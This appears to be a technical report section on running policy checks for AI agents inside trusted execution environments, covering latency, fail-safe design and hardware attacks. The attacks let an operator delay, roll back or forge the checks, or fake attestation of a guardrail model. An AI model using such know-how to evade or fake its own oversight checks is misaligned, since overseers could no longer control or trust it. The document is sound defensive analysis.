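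Confidential virtual machines can similarly keep idle processors awake so that they do not exit. On the large TDX machine running BERT, this raised throughput by 18%, but the virtual processors then appeared fully busy to the host all the time. A company that rents a virtual machine by the hour may not mind, because it pays for the processors whether they sleep or not. On its own servers, it would lose capacity that other programs could have used. As a compromise, Linux can keep an idle processor awake for a short time before halting it.

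Batching spreads a fixed delay over several actions. If an agent proposes five tool calls at once, it can send them to the policy engine together and get five verdicts back in one trip. This saves only microseconds in crossings, but it could save much more if each trip also involves a network connection or a signed proof. However, the first call has to wait until the last one is ready. The engine also has to count the earlier calls in the batch when it checks each later one, or it could approve five transfers under a rule that allows one.

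Moving more of the software inside the boundary eliminates crossings. Misono and colleagues found a small example on SEV-SNP. Programs sometimes query the processor for its features, and in an ordinary virtual machine the hypervisor handles the query in 1.1 microseconds. A confidential machine can keep some of the results in a protected page and look them up in 0.7 microseconds. In the payment example, the company could put the gateway that holds the bank credentials in the same TEE as the policy engine. The verdict would then never leave protected memory, and the operator could not remove the line that verifies it.

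Moving another component into the trusted execution environment enlarges the trusted computing base. A gateway is a better candidate than an agent because it is usually much smaller and does not follow instructions from documents. An agent moved inside would need a second barrier between it and the governance rules.

The policy engine can also save time on the audit log by returning its verdict before it writes the record to disk, and by writing several entries at once to reduce the number of trips to the disk. Omega batches its entries this way. It also bypasses the operating system's usual path to storage, writes only encrypted data to the shared memory, and keeps checking whether the disk has finished, which avoids exits but uses processor time. Bodea and colleagues found that confidential virtual machines completed 28% fewer small random reads and 16% fewer writes per second than ordinary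 ones.

Waiting for the disk is worth the short delay, because a sudden shutdown could otherwise lose the latest entries. Prifti and colleagues took 0.127 milliseconds to add an entry to a log on an unprotected machine, and the extra disk delay on TDX would raise that to about 0.18 milliseconds. Waiting this long for every payment would barely slow an agent that takes seconds over each step. The engine could use delayed logging only for frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as reading a web page.

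## Which agents can wait for an isolated check

A real-time system has to finish every piece of work before its deadline, so being fast on average is not enough. A payment agent can tolerate a check that usually takes 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes ten seconds, because the delay only means that a supplier gets paid ten seconds late. A drone that waits ten seconds for permission to steer will probably crash.

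Engineers describe a repeating task with three numbers: C, the longest time it can take, T, the interval between runs, and D, the time by which each run must finish. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) uses this model for a system that checks motor commands in TrustZone. If a governance check adds a delay of a, the task can meet its deadline only if

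C + a ≤ D.

The formula in the previous section gives a only if every term in it is a worst-case value. Omega's policy check takes 39.8 milliseconds on average, which doesn't show how long the slowest checks take.

Tail latency, the delay of the slowest few checks, matters more as an agent makes more decisions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their daily work. The agents averaged about 11 tool calls per request. If every call were checked and 1% of checks were late, independently at random, about one request in ten would include a late check. At the same rate, a control loop that runs a thousand times a second, with a check each time, would miss about ten deadlines every second.

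The worst delays can be far longer than the average. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes a system that lets programs in TrustZone use services from an ordinary Linux system. On a Raspberry Pi, a read request took 3 microseconds on average and 585 at worst. In a one-millisecond control cycle, the average read would take up 0.3% of the time and the slowest more than half. Deleting a small file took 57 microseconds on average, but the slowest deletion took 4.1 milliseconds, or just over four cycles. Much of this delay comes from Linux rather than the isolation. Without any TEE, opening a file normally took 14 microseconds but once took 935. These maximums are only the longest delays observed in testing, and delays could be longer on a busier device.

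### Four rates of decision

The table compares two delays from earlier sections with the time different decisions allow. The 10-microsecond crossing is typical of a switch between SEV-SNP's privilege levels, and the 40-millisecond check is Omega's.

| Decision | Time per decision | Added by one 10 µs crossing | Added by a 40 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | 2.7 seconds | 0.0004% | 1.5% |
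| Write a token | 20 milliseconds | 0.05% | 200% |
| Send a motor command | 1 millisecond | 1% | 40 cycles |
| Place a trade | 10 microseconds | 100% | 4,000 trades' worth of time |

The times for tool calls and tokens come from measurements of working agents. The times for the motor and the trade are round figures for a fast control loop and a fast trading program. A crossing fits comfortably within all of these times except the trade's, but the check fits only within a tool call. The check would triple the time per token and miss the motor's deadline by a wide margin.

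### Agents that call tools

*Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) reports timings for 3,549 steps of customer-service agents, most of them on AgentCore, Amazon's hosting service for agents. Sreenivasa works for Amazon but did the study independently. The agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each model call, and 90% of the waits fell between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. A 40-millisecond check would add 2.4% to a 1.7-second wait. Each extra token in the model's answer took about 19.4 milliseconds, so the check delays the user about as much as two more tokens would.

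Coding agents leave even more time for a check. In Zhu and colleagues' records, a typical step produced 214 tokens, which takes roughly five or six seconds at the median speeds they found. About 70% of Claude Code's tool calls finished within a second. A check could easily take longer than reading a file, but the user would still wait mainly for the model.

Codex already delays each tool call while it starts the command, passes on the result and gets permission. The median delay was 0.13 seconds, but the slowest 1% of calls were delayed by 10 seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these long delays come from waiting for a person or an automatic check to approve the call. Omega's check takes about 0.04 seconds, so a person who takes ten seconds to click "allow" delays the agent 250 times as long.

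Tool-calling agents can therefore wait for an isolated rule check, and usually for a guardrail model too. Jin and colleagues measured 0.55 seconds for Llama Guard in an enclave, which would lengthen a 2.7-second model call by about 20%. Users might notice the delay but would probably accept it.

A company could still create long delays by sharing one policy engine among too many agents. An engine that handles one 40-millisecond check at a time can complete at most 25 a second. Sixty agents that each request a check every 2.7 seconds would send about 22 a second, so requests would often queue. More processors would fix this. In a simulation by Sreenivasa, 64 conversations shared one environment for the agent's own code, and 99% of replies came no more than 40 milliseconds late.

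Benchmarks can also make checks look faster than they will be in use. Sreenivasa found that, on a desktop computer, the agent's own code used 1.9 to 4.7 times as much processor time after a realistic wait as when steps ran back to back. Engineers should therefore time a policy engine with realistic gaps between requests.

### Robots and trading programs

A one-millisecond control loop is too fast for both a 40-millisecond policy check and a language model, which takes 20 milliseconds to write a single token. An AI agent that directs a fast machine therefore has to give goals to a faster program, which works out the individual commands.

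In the drone that Habeeb and Chen built, a ground station sends objectives, a small onboard computer plans a path between them and steers around obstacles, and a separate autopilot keeps the drone stable. They suggest adding a program on Linux that uses a camera to look for fires or lost hikers. The program could propose new objectives but could not command the motors, so an attacker who took it over could do much less damage.

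Governance can follow the same division. The isolated policy engine checks each new objective, which may arrive only every few seconds. A much simpler program enforces fixed limits, such as a maximum speed, on every command. Checking a command against a limit takes almost no time, so nearly all the delay comes from the crossing. If the crossing takes 10 microseconds, the delay is about 1% of the cycle.

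Small devices may not have even that much time. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) treats switching into TrustZone as too slow to do for every motor command. Its system uses game theory to choose which commands to check. This saves time but gives up complete mediation, so a harmful command may go unchecked. Enforcing fixed limits on every command seems safer if the processor can do it in time.

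In fast trading, the crossing alone would use up the ten microseconds. Shared memory of the kind that Weisse and colleagues tested avoids the crossing, but the rules still have to run, and Microsoft's toolkit typically needed almost nine microseconds for that even without isolation. There is time for a few comparisons, such as a check against a maximum order size, but not for a general policy engine. The agent could instead choose the trading program's strategy and limits in advance, which would give an isolated engine plenty of time to check them.

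### Enforcing rules token by token

Checking each token with a policy engine would be far too slow. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes building the rules into how the model picks tokens, so that it cannot write a forbidden action.

Before each token, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes that token more likely. EHV compiles the policy into an automaton, a table that lists which tokens may follow from each state. Enforcement then takes three steps:

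1. The program finds the automaton's current state from the text so far.
2. It looks up the set of tokens allowed in that state.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

Sharma's example is an AI system that recommends children's doses of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug. A regulator cuts the maximum dose from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. If the model has written "0.7", the new automaton might allow 0 to 5 as the next digit and block 6 to 9.

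The masking program runs in a TEE so that the operator cannot change the rules. Sharma estimates that attesting it takes over 200 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to generate ten tokens at 20 milliseconds each. EHV therefore attests the policy once per epoch, which lasts 60 seconds in the medical example. Between attestations, the program only compares the hash of its current policy with the hash from the last attestation. A 60-second epoch covers 3,000 tokens, so attestation adds an average of about 0.07 milliseconds per token.

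Sharma's target is a total enforcement delay of less than one millisecond, or 5% of the 20 milliseconds taken to generate a token. Sharma acknowledges that the paper reports no latency measurements and sets out a plan for testing the target on AMD's hardware. The estimate of 0.033 milliseconds for applying the mask is also untested on a protected machine. Sharma checked the design's logic, but not its speed, with a program that explores every state of a simplified system. The program covered 324 states with one agent and three possible actions and found no way for a forbidden action to get through.

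*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) measured how long existing tools take to work out the mask for one token. LLGuidance took between 0.07 and 1.8 milliseconds, depending mostly on how complex the rules were. XGrammar took between 26 and 649 milliseconds, longer than the model takes to generate the token. The researchers were proposing a competing method, so they had an interest in showing that the existing ones are slow.

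*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports much smaller delays in tests of a complete system for running models. The tests required the output to be valid JSON, a common format for tool calls. With eight requests running at once, this requirement slowed Qwen3-8B from 1,155 to 908 tokens a second and Llama 3.1 8B from 1,121 to 1,063. If each request gets one token per round, that adds about 1.9 milliseconds per round for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. Current software avoids much of the delay by preparing the mask of allowed tokens while the model is still computing.

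Sharma's target therefore looks achievable for simple rules, though one of these two models missed it even without the delay a TEE would add. Complex policies could take much longer. Sharma warns that combining many independent rules can multiply the number of states in the automaton.

The paper is also unclear about where the masking happens. Its diagram shows an untrusted GPU sending the scores to a TEE on the CPU, which masks them. Elsewhere, Sharma describes the GPU applying a mask that the TEE prepared in advance to save time. This faster arrangement needs a confidential GPU, because the operator could make an untrusted one ignore the mask, and protecting the rules would then achieve nothing.

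Token masking can also be used in fewer settings than a check on tool calls, because only whoever runs the model can mask its tokens. A company that rents a model over the internet would need its provider to do it. The method also checks the form of an action, not its effects. Sharma notes that a dose within the permitted range can still hurt a patient who takes another drug, and EHV would record that dose as compliant.

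### How old the rules can be

Speed also matters when a policy changes. Sharma defines governance latency as the time between a decision to change a rule and its enforcement. In the medical example, 5,000 copies of the system each make 100 recommendations an hour. If the hospital needs 14 days to apply a new dose limit, the copies make 168 million recommendations under the old limit.

With EHV, a rule that arrives just after an attestation may have to wait up to 59 seconds for the next period. At 500,000 recommendations an hour, the number made under the old rule is at most

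500,000 ÷ 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194.

Sharma calls this an improvement of five orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 20,500, or roughly four orders. Most of the 8,194 recommendations would also be harmless, because only two or three would break the new limit at the 0.03% rate Sharma assumes elsewhere.

The comparison with 14 days overstates EHV's advantage. Those days include reviewing the treatment guidelines, getting a committee's approval and retraining staff, and a hospital using EHV would still need to do at least some of this. An ordinary policy engine that fetched its rules once a minute would also have a delay of about 60 seconds. Most of the improvement comes from automating the update, which requires neither token masking nor a TEE.

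A shorter period reduces the delay but requires more attestations. With a period of ten seconds, at most 1,250 recommendations would follow an old rule, and attestation would take 2% of the time instead of 0.3%. In an emergency, EHV can send a signal that forces a new attestation at once, which Sharma expects to cut the delay to less than a second. An attacker who blocks that signal can keep the old rule in force until the period ends.

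Switching rules while the model is writing is also difficult. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) notes that fast masking tools work best when the rules are fixed or known in advance, and studies what happens when new ones arrive partway through the text. EHV prepares the new automaton in the background and switches to it only between actions. Sharma writes that this lets rules already received take effect before the next period begins. If so, 8,194 is a worst case and the usual number would be lower.

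### The host decides when the check runs

These timings assume that the protected code can run when it needs to. But the host can pause a TEE in SGX, SEV-SNP or TDX, so the worst-case delay, a, has no upper limit and no deadline can be guaranteed, even with faster hardware.

An attacker who controls the host can delay the check without stopping it. Habeeb and Chen describe, for example, responding slowly when a program needs a page of memory or delaying the result of a file read. They doubt that SGX can ever guarantee real-time availability, because it depends on the untrusted operating system for scheduling and memory management. Bodea and colleagues assume that an attacker may delay or reorder the work of Omega's agents, but they exclude denial-of-service attacks from Omega's threat model.

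An honest cloud provider can reserve processors for a customer and keep most delays short, which is enough for a company that wants 99.9% of its checks to finish within a tenth of a second. A machine that could injure someone needs a stronger guarantee if the TEE is supposed to guard against the provider itself.

The host may also interfere with the policy engine's clock. An engine that must stop 60 seconds after its last attestation needs a clock that the host cannot slow or reset. Otherwise the host could pause the engine for an hour and resume it with the clock unchanged, and the engine would still treat its old rules as current. EHV orders policy updates without using clock time, but its 60-second limit still depends on a clock.

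### Designs that guarantee processor time

Some systems for robots and vehicles put the scheduler inside the TEE. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *RT-TEE* that keeping data secret and code unaltered is not enough for a self-driving car, which must also finish its calculations in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Their system runs on Arm TrustZone, where the protected operating system has higher privileges than the ordinary one. In WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022), Chenyang Lu, one of the researchers, explains that real-time systems traditionally rely on a scheduler in the operating system, and that attackers can compromise the operating system.

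RT-TEE needs three things from the hardware:

- The TEE must be able to control access to the machine's devices and other resources.
- A secure timer must be able to take the processor back from untrusted software.
- The clock must be one that untrusted software cannot change.

In RT-TEE, a small trusted scheduler divides the processor's time between the protected and ordinary parts of the system. The ordinary part can then use its own, more complicated scheduler, which does not have to be trusted. Other protected code limits which device settings untrusted programs can change and how long they can occupy a device.

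Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Demo* why these limits matter. They simulated an attacker who halves the processor's speed while a drone is working out its position. With an ordinary TrustZone operating system, the drone strayed more than three metres off course, enough to crash into machinery in the factory hall. The TEE had kept the data secret and the code intact, but the calculations took too long. RT-TEE blocked the change of speed, and the error stayed small. The researchers also tested the system on a real drone.

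Programs in such systems often have no access to networks or files, because the code for these would make the TEE much larger. Ringmaster lets a protected program get this access through Linux. The program writes its requests into memory that it shares with Linux, continues its own work, and checks later for an answer. Linux can leave a request unanswered, but it cannot make the program wait. A trusted scheduler gives each side a fixed allowance of processor time and interrupts Linux when its allowance runs out.

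Habeeb and Chen tested this on their drone. When the path planner ran as an ordinary Linux program and an attacker killed it, the drone failed to avoid an obstacle. When the planner ran under Ringmaster, they could not make the drone fail, even by crashing Linux. The trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux. The guarantee does not cover hardware attacks or delays from shared caches and memory.

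*Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) deals with small devices on which nothing can interrupt code in the TEE. If that code runs too long, the real-time operating system outside the TEE loses track of time and may miss its deadlines. Designers therefore have to limit how long each check can run.

These designs suit a drone or a car much better than a cloud server. On a drone, one manufacturer can decide how to divide the processor, but a cloud provider is unlikely to let a customer's TEE take processors away from the hypervisor that everyone else on the machine depends on. Even on small devices, Habeeb and Chen found few real products that use a TEE to guarantee availability, and most use it for secure start-up or encryption.

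### When no verdict arrives

A system that cannot complete a check can fail closed, by blocking the action, or fail open, by allowing it. EHV fails closed. After 60 seconds without a successful attestation, it blocks every action until attestation works again.

Failing closed protects patients from doses based on old rules, but Sharma acknowledges that an attacker could halt every agent in the area by jamming the network or cutting off the attestation service. Sharma suggests providing several routes to the service. Failing closed is reasonable here because a doctor can still choose a dose without the agent's recommendation, but it would be dangerous for an agent that raises the alarm when a patient stops breathing.

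A company should judge a fail-open rule, which lets actions proceed when the policy engine is unavailable, by the worst action it would allow rather than by the average one. Even when outages are rare and few actions are harmful, an attacker, such as an operator who can switch the policy engine off, can time an outage to let a harmful action through.

Blocking every command would make a drone in flight fall, and allowing every command would give an attacker control of it. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang criticise the common practice of crashing a program when it detects an attack, because a missed calculation in these systems can cause physical harm. Their system, Gecko, instead tries to recover from the attack in time.

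A simpler solution is to keep a safe action ready. In Habeeb and Chen's security model, a protected program must send a valid command by a deadline, but its instructions are in a message held by an untrusted system. Checking and sending a command takes at most half the available time, so the program can wait for the message during the first half. If nothing valid has arrived by then, it sends a backup command, which for a drone might be to hover or land. The backup has to run inside a TEE with guaranteed processor time, or an attacker could stop it too.

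### Checking before, during or after an action

A check that makes the agent wait for a verdict gives the strongest protection because it stops forbidden actions before they happen, but it adds its full delay to every action. It suits payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, which are hard to undo and which agents carry out slowly enough to tolerate the delay.

A parallel check lets the action start and stops it if the verdict is bad. The number of actions that get through before the system halts is roughly

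actions per second × check time.

A robot that sends 1,000 motor commands a second would carry out 40 of them during a 40-millisecond check and 550 during a call to Llama Guard. An arm moving at one metre a second would travel 4 centimetres during the check and 55 during the call. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the arm might hit. Running checks while the agent keeps working also suits a coding agent that edits files in a sandbox, if the system can restore the old files.

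An operator who controls the machine can defeat parallel checking if the agent runs until it receives an order to stop, because pausing the TEE prevents it from sending that order. The gateway could instead require a fresh signed permission from the TEE every few seconds and stop the agent when one doesn't arrive. Pausing the TEE would then stop the agent within one permission period.

Checking actions afterwards adds only the time needed to write the log. It cannot prevent harm, so it suits actions that are frequent and easy to reverse, such as reading public web pages. It can also reveal patterns that checks of single actions would miss, such as the slow copying of a customer list over several days.

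Prifti and colleagues make a similar distinction for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and steps in if something goes wrong. In their language, this choice is part of the process specification, because oversight rules hidden in an agent's code tend to miss new types of action.

| Action | When to check | If the check is unavailable |
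|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier or delete records | Before | Block the action |
| Write a tool call token by token | During writing, with a mask, if the rules are simple | Do not carry out the call |
| Edit files in a sandbox | In parallel | Pause, and restore the old files if necessary |
| Read a public web page | Afterwards | Continue, but keep the log |
| Give a robot a new destination | Before | Keep the last approved destination, or stop safely |
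| Send a motor command | Before, against a few fixed limits | Use a safe backup command |
| Change a trading program's limits | Before | Keep the old limits |
| Place a fast trade | Before, inside the trading program | Stop trading |

One agent may need several of these. The payment agent can look up a supplier's website with just a log entry, and prepare the transfer while the policy engine is still working. It has to wait only at the last step, when the gateway sends the money.

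## Whether the isolation holds against whoever owns the machine

Chipmakers designed server TEEs mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. These customers worry about a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The provider itself has little to gain from spying on one customer and could lose many others if it were caught.

Governance code may have to hold against a more determined opponent, the machine's owner. Suppose a bank accepts payments from a company's agent only because the company's policy engine has approved them. The company may own the server, keep it in a room the bank never enters, and profit from a weaker check.

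Intel and AMD do not promise that their TEEs will stop a company that owns the machine, because both exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that many projects still use TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join from any location with a machine that passes attestation.

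A machine's owner can attack a TEE through the server's software or by tampering with its memory modules, while a remote intruder can usually attack only through software.

### Attacks through the server's software

Some of these attacks only leak information. The hypervisor cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory, but on many AMD processors it can watch the encrypted contents change. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so when a ciphertext reappears, the hypervisor learns that the data has returned to an earlier value. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews attacks that recovered secrets this way, and others that extracted cryptographic keys using the processor's performance counters and power readings. AMD's recent designs can hide the ciphertext and the counters from the hypervisor.

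A malicious hypervisor can also run the virtual machine one instruction at a time, which makes small leaks much easier to interpret. Wilke demonstrated this on SEV-SNP in a doctoral dissertation and found a flaw in the mechanism Intel built into TDX to detect single-stepping.

StackWarp, an attack disclosed in January 2026, changes what the protected code does. A processor uses a register called the stack pointer to find a program's temporary data and the place to resume after a function finishes. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) shows that a malicious host can shift this pointer inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, so that the program uses the wrong data or resumes in the wrong place. The attacker needs privileged control of the host but no special equipment.

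According to CISPA, the German research centre where the team works, the researchers demonstrated the attack on OpenSSH (a remote login program), sudo (which grants administrator rights) and RSA keys. An attacker who can bypass a login check could probably make a policy engine approve a payment its rules forbid. AMD has released microcode patches that operators can install while the server is running.

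Other attacks interfere with the protection while the server is setting it up. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) redirected traffic on the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip, which caused the Secure Processor to set up the system incorrectly. The host could then read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

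*Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, which makes the Secure Processor and the main processor hold different versions of the same memory. The host can use this to read and write inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation.

AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates for many of these flaws, including Fabricked and StackWarp, but researchers keep finding more. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports two further attacks from November 2026. Skyfall lets a malicious hypervisor read a protected virtual machine's data. Mior also lets it change the data and fake the attestation report, but the attacker must control the server's BIOS (its start-up firmware) as well.

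StackWarp, Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and Skyfall all affect AMD. This is only weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, because researchers may have studied AMD's more closely. AMD published part of the Secure Processor's firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin note that a researcher then found several flaws in it.

### A stolen root secret

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not undermine attestations from newer firmware. Each version of the firmware has a security number, v, from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip gives that version the secret

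s(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R),

where R is the chip's root secret and H is a one-way hash function, which the chip applies 255 − v times. Firmware with number 10 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for number 9, but it cannot get the one for number 11, because nobody can run H backwards. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore cannot sign as newer firmware, and a bank can protect itself by refusing reports from old versions.

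Shen and Qin extracted R from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host and its firmware, which any owner has, but did not have to physically tamper with the machine. Anyone who knows R can calculate the secret for every firmware version and use it to sign attestation reports that appear to come from fully updated firmware.

The researchers told AMD about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security brief on the first part in May. Most of the fixes Shen and Qin propose require changing the hardware or the read-only start-up code, which AMD cannot replace in chips it has already sold. A cautious bank might therefore stop accepting reports from Milan processors whose owner it does not trust.

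### Tampering with the memory

The remaining attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and carries all the data the processor sends to that module. The processor encrypts this data, so an attacker reading it from the interposer should get only ciphertext.

The weakness is again deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks, explains that server TEEs vary the encryption with the memory address but not with time. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers also varied it on every write, which protected against this kind of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave that up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

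In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to steal the key that an Intel machine uses for attestation. The processor uses a fresh secret number for each signature, and pieces of that number determine which values it looks up in a table. The researchers worked out the number by recognising the ciphertext of each value as it passed through the interposer. They needed only one signature, because the key can be calculated from the signature and its secret number.

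Attacks like this used to be expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could learn which parts of memory an enclave was using. Chuang and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for that kind of equipment. They built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

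| Attack | Cost of the equipment | Products affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | The attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Reading, corrupting or replaying protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation key, and signing keys from inside AMD virtual machines |
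| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Making the processor read old data as if it were current |

The price given for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of the attack's inventors work. SC Media reports in *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* that WireTap extracted the key within 45 minutes. According to The Hacker News, a DDRop attacker needs only brief access to the machine to insert the interposer, but must already control the server's software. The machine's owner has physical access and control of the software, and can take as long as the attack requires.

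Battering RAM shows why a check at start-up is not enough. An earlier attack, BadRAM, altered a memory module so that two addresses led to the same place, so the attacker could reach protected memory by an unprotected route. heise online's *BadRAM* reports that this let attackers replay old data and manipulate attestation on SEV-SNP. SGX and TDX check for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check and creates the duplicates later.

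Neither AMD nor Intel has offered a general fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel takes the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and does not plan to list them in the public register of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the later TEE.fail attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but does not change Intel's position.

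Intel recommends a mode on newer Xeons that checks memory integrity and gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel does not claim that this mode stops an interposer that only reads. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so they expect these attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

### What the company could do to the payment check

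If the company can read the policy engine's memory, it can copy the signing key and approve its own payments. It can also read any secrets outsiders supplied, such as an auditor's test questions.

If the company can alter the engine's memory or the order in which its code runs, it can turn a refusal into an approval. The engine may then sign the payment with its genuine key, and the log may record a normal decision.

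Replaying old memory is less obvious but could be just as useful to an attacker. The table that SEV-SNP uses to track memory pages stops the hypervisor from putting back an old page. DDRop bypasses the table by discarding data on its way to the memory module, where the table has no effect. Suppose the bank removes a fraudulent supplier from the approved list. The engine writes the new list to memory, the interposer drops the write, and the engine keeps reading the old list. The same method could undo an increase in the day's spending total or remove the latest entry from a log held in memory. The DDRop paper does not include a test on a policy engine, and dropping exactly the right write might be difficult.

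EHV, the system Sharma proposes, has some protection against the reuse of old policies. Policy writers sign each policy with a key they keep outside the TEE, so the operator cannot forge one. Each update also carries a vector clock, a set of counters that shows which updates came before it, so nobody can pass off an old policy as new by changing its date. But the engine must store a record of the latest update it has received, and if the operator can roll back that record, the engine could accept an old policy again.

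A simple defence is to keep a record of the latest policy and log entry outside the machine. The bank can store the latest policy's number and refuse any payment token that names an older one. It can also store a hash of the latest log entry to detect whether the company later presents a shortened log. This adds one short message whenever the policy or log changes, but it works only while the engine's signing key remains secret.

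### Why a forged attestation is worse

An operator who can forge an attestation does not need to run the policy engine at all, which goes further than stealing its secrets or changing its decisions. Chuang and colleagues signed attestation reports for software that had no TEE protection, and a verifier could not tell these reports from real ones.

The stolen key also works for other machines. A company could buy one second-hand server, extract its attestation key, and use the key to vouch for ordinary servers anywhere. The researchers took their key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date, so refusing outdated machines would not have helped.

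Forging attestation reports also defeats protections that depend on attestation. If a bank releases the key for signing payment tokens in response to a forged report, the key goes directly to the company. An auditor might likewise send secret test questions to a fake enclave.

Confidential GPUs have the same problem because they rely on the main processor's TEE. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the work on an unprotected GPU. A company could use this trick to claim it runs a large guardrail model when it runs a small one or none.

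Forgery is less serious for a company that uses a TEE only to restrain its own administrators, because the company can inspect the server itself. A bank or regulator may have only the signed report. If forgery costs less than $1,000 and the guardrail costs more than that to run each month, a dishonest company has a good financial reason to forge.

### Defences and what they cost

Firmware updates fix many of the software attacks, but they can take months to reach customers. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December, after the researchers had published the attack, and customers must then get the BIOS update from their server maker. A dishonest operator could choose not to install it. The bank can refuse reports from old firmware versions, but it would then also block honest companies that are still waiting for the fix.

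Chipmakers can also revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only after someone discovers the leak, which may never happen if an operator uses the stolen key quietly.

Many processors let two threads run on one core at the same time. StackWarp exploits this sharing, so switching it off is a sensible precaution on a server without the patch, though it does not stop an interposer. Switching it off also reduces the server's capacity for programs that use many threads, which matters little for a policy engine that applies a few rules but more for a server full of agents.

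A machine in a well-guarded data centre is much harder to tamper with, so many defences try to establish where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to provide evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Intel suggests that a platform's owner can identify the machines it controls by their certificates. AMD lets cloud providers load their own signing keys into the chips they operate, so a bank could accept only reports signed with a particular provider's key. But that key is no safer than the chip secret used to deliver it, so a flaw like the one in AMD's Milan chips could expose it too.

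The strictest version is a list of individual processors that the verifier knows to be in safe places. A key stolen from any other processor is then useless. The bank has to update the list whenever the provider replaces a server, and a company cannot quickly move its policy engine to another provider. Both the bank and the company also have to trust the provider to guard its machines, which confidential computing was supposed to make less necessary. *TEE Anchor* similarly relies on endorsement by organisations.

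If the company insists on using its own server, the bank could put the server in a tamper-evident case and send inspectors to check it. The bank would have to do this before the company had ever been alone with the server, because a key copied earlier would still work. Inspectors would also have to check that nothing was between the memory modules and their slots, then return without warning to examine the seals. This might be affordable for a few machines that approve very large payments, but it would be hard to justify for thousands of ordinary agents. Seals also don't protect against an owner who attacks through the software.

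The bank could require approval from two policy engines, one on an Intel processor and one on an AMD processor. If both run at the same time, the agent waits only for the slower one, though the company has to maintain two systems. This should work well against a flaw in one chipmaker's firmware, but it works badly against an interposer, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both chipmakers' processors. An owner who has learned to build one interposer needs only a little more money and effort to attack the second machine.

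The bank should also give each policy engine its own signing key, so that a successful attack on one server exposes only the payments that server can approve. The blockchain network Secret shared one master key among all the enclaves that checked its transactions, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by breaking into a single enclave.

### Which operators a TEE can bind

A TEE protects best against a company that rents its machines, because the cloud provider controls the hypervisor and the hardware. The company then cannot carry out these attacks on the machine running the policy engine unless someone at the provider helps. The bank still has to confirm where that machine is, because the company could otherwise forge a report on its own server and claim it came from the cloud.

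| Operator | What it controls | Whether a TEE can bind it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company that rents protected virtual machines from an honest cloud provider | Neither the hypervisor nor the hardware | Yes, if outsiders can confirm that the machine belongs to the provider |
| An administrator with only remote access to the company's servers | The host's software | Partly, if the company installs every update and avoids chips with unfixable flaws |
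| A company that owns its servers | The software and the hardware | No, unless outsiders guard the hardware |
| A cloud provider that wants to cheat | The software and the hardware | No, although it risks its reputation |

Renting a whole physical server is closer to owning one, because the customer usually controls the hypervisor. A server rented this way should count as protected only against physical attacks.

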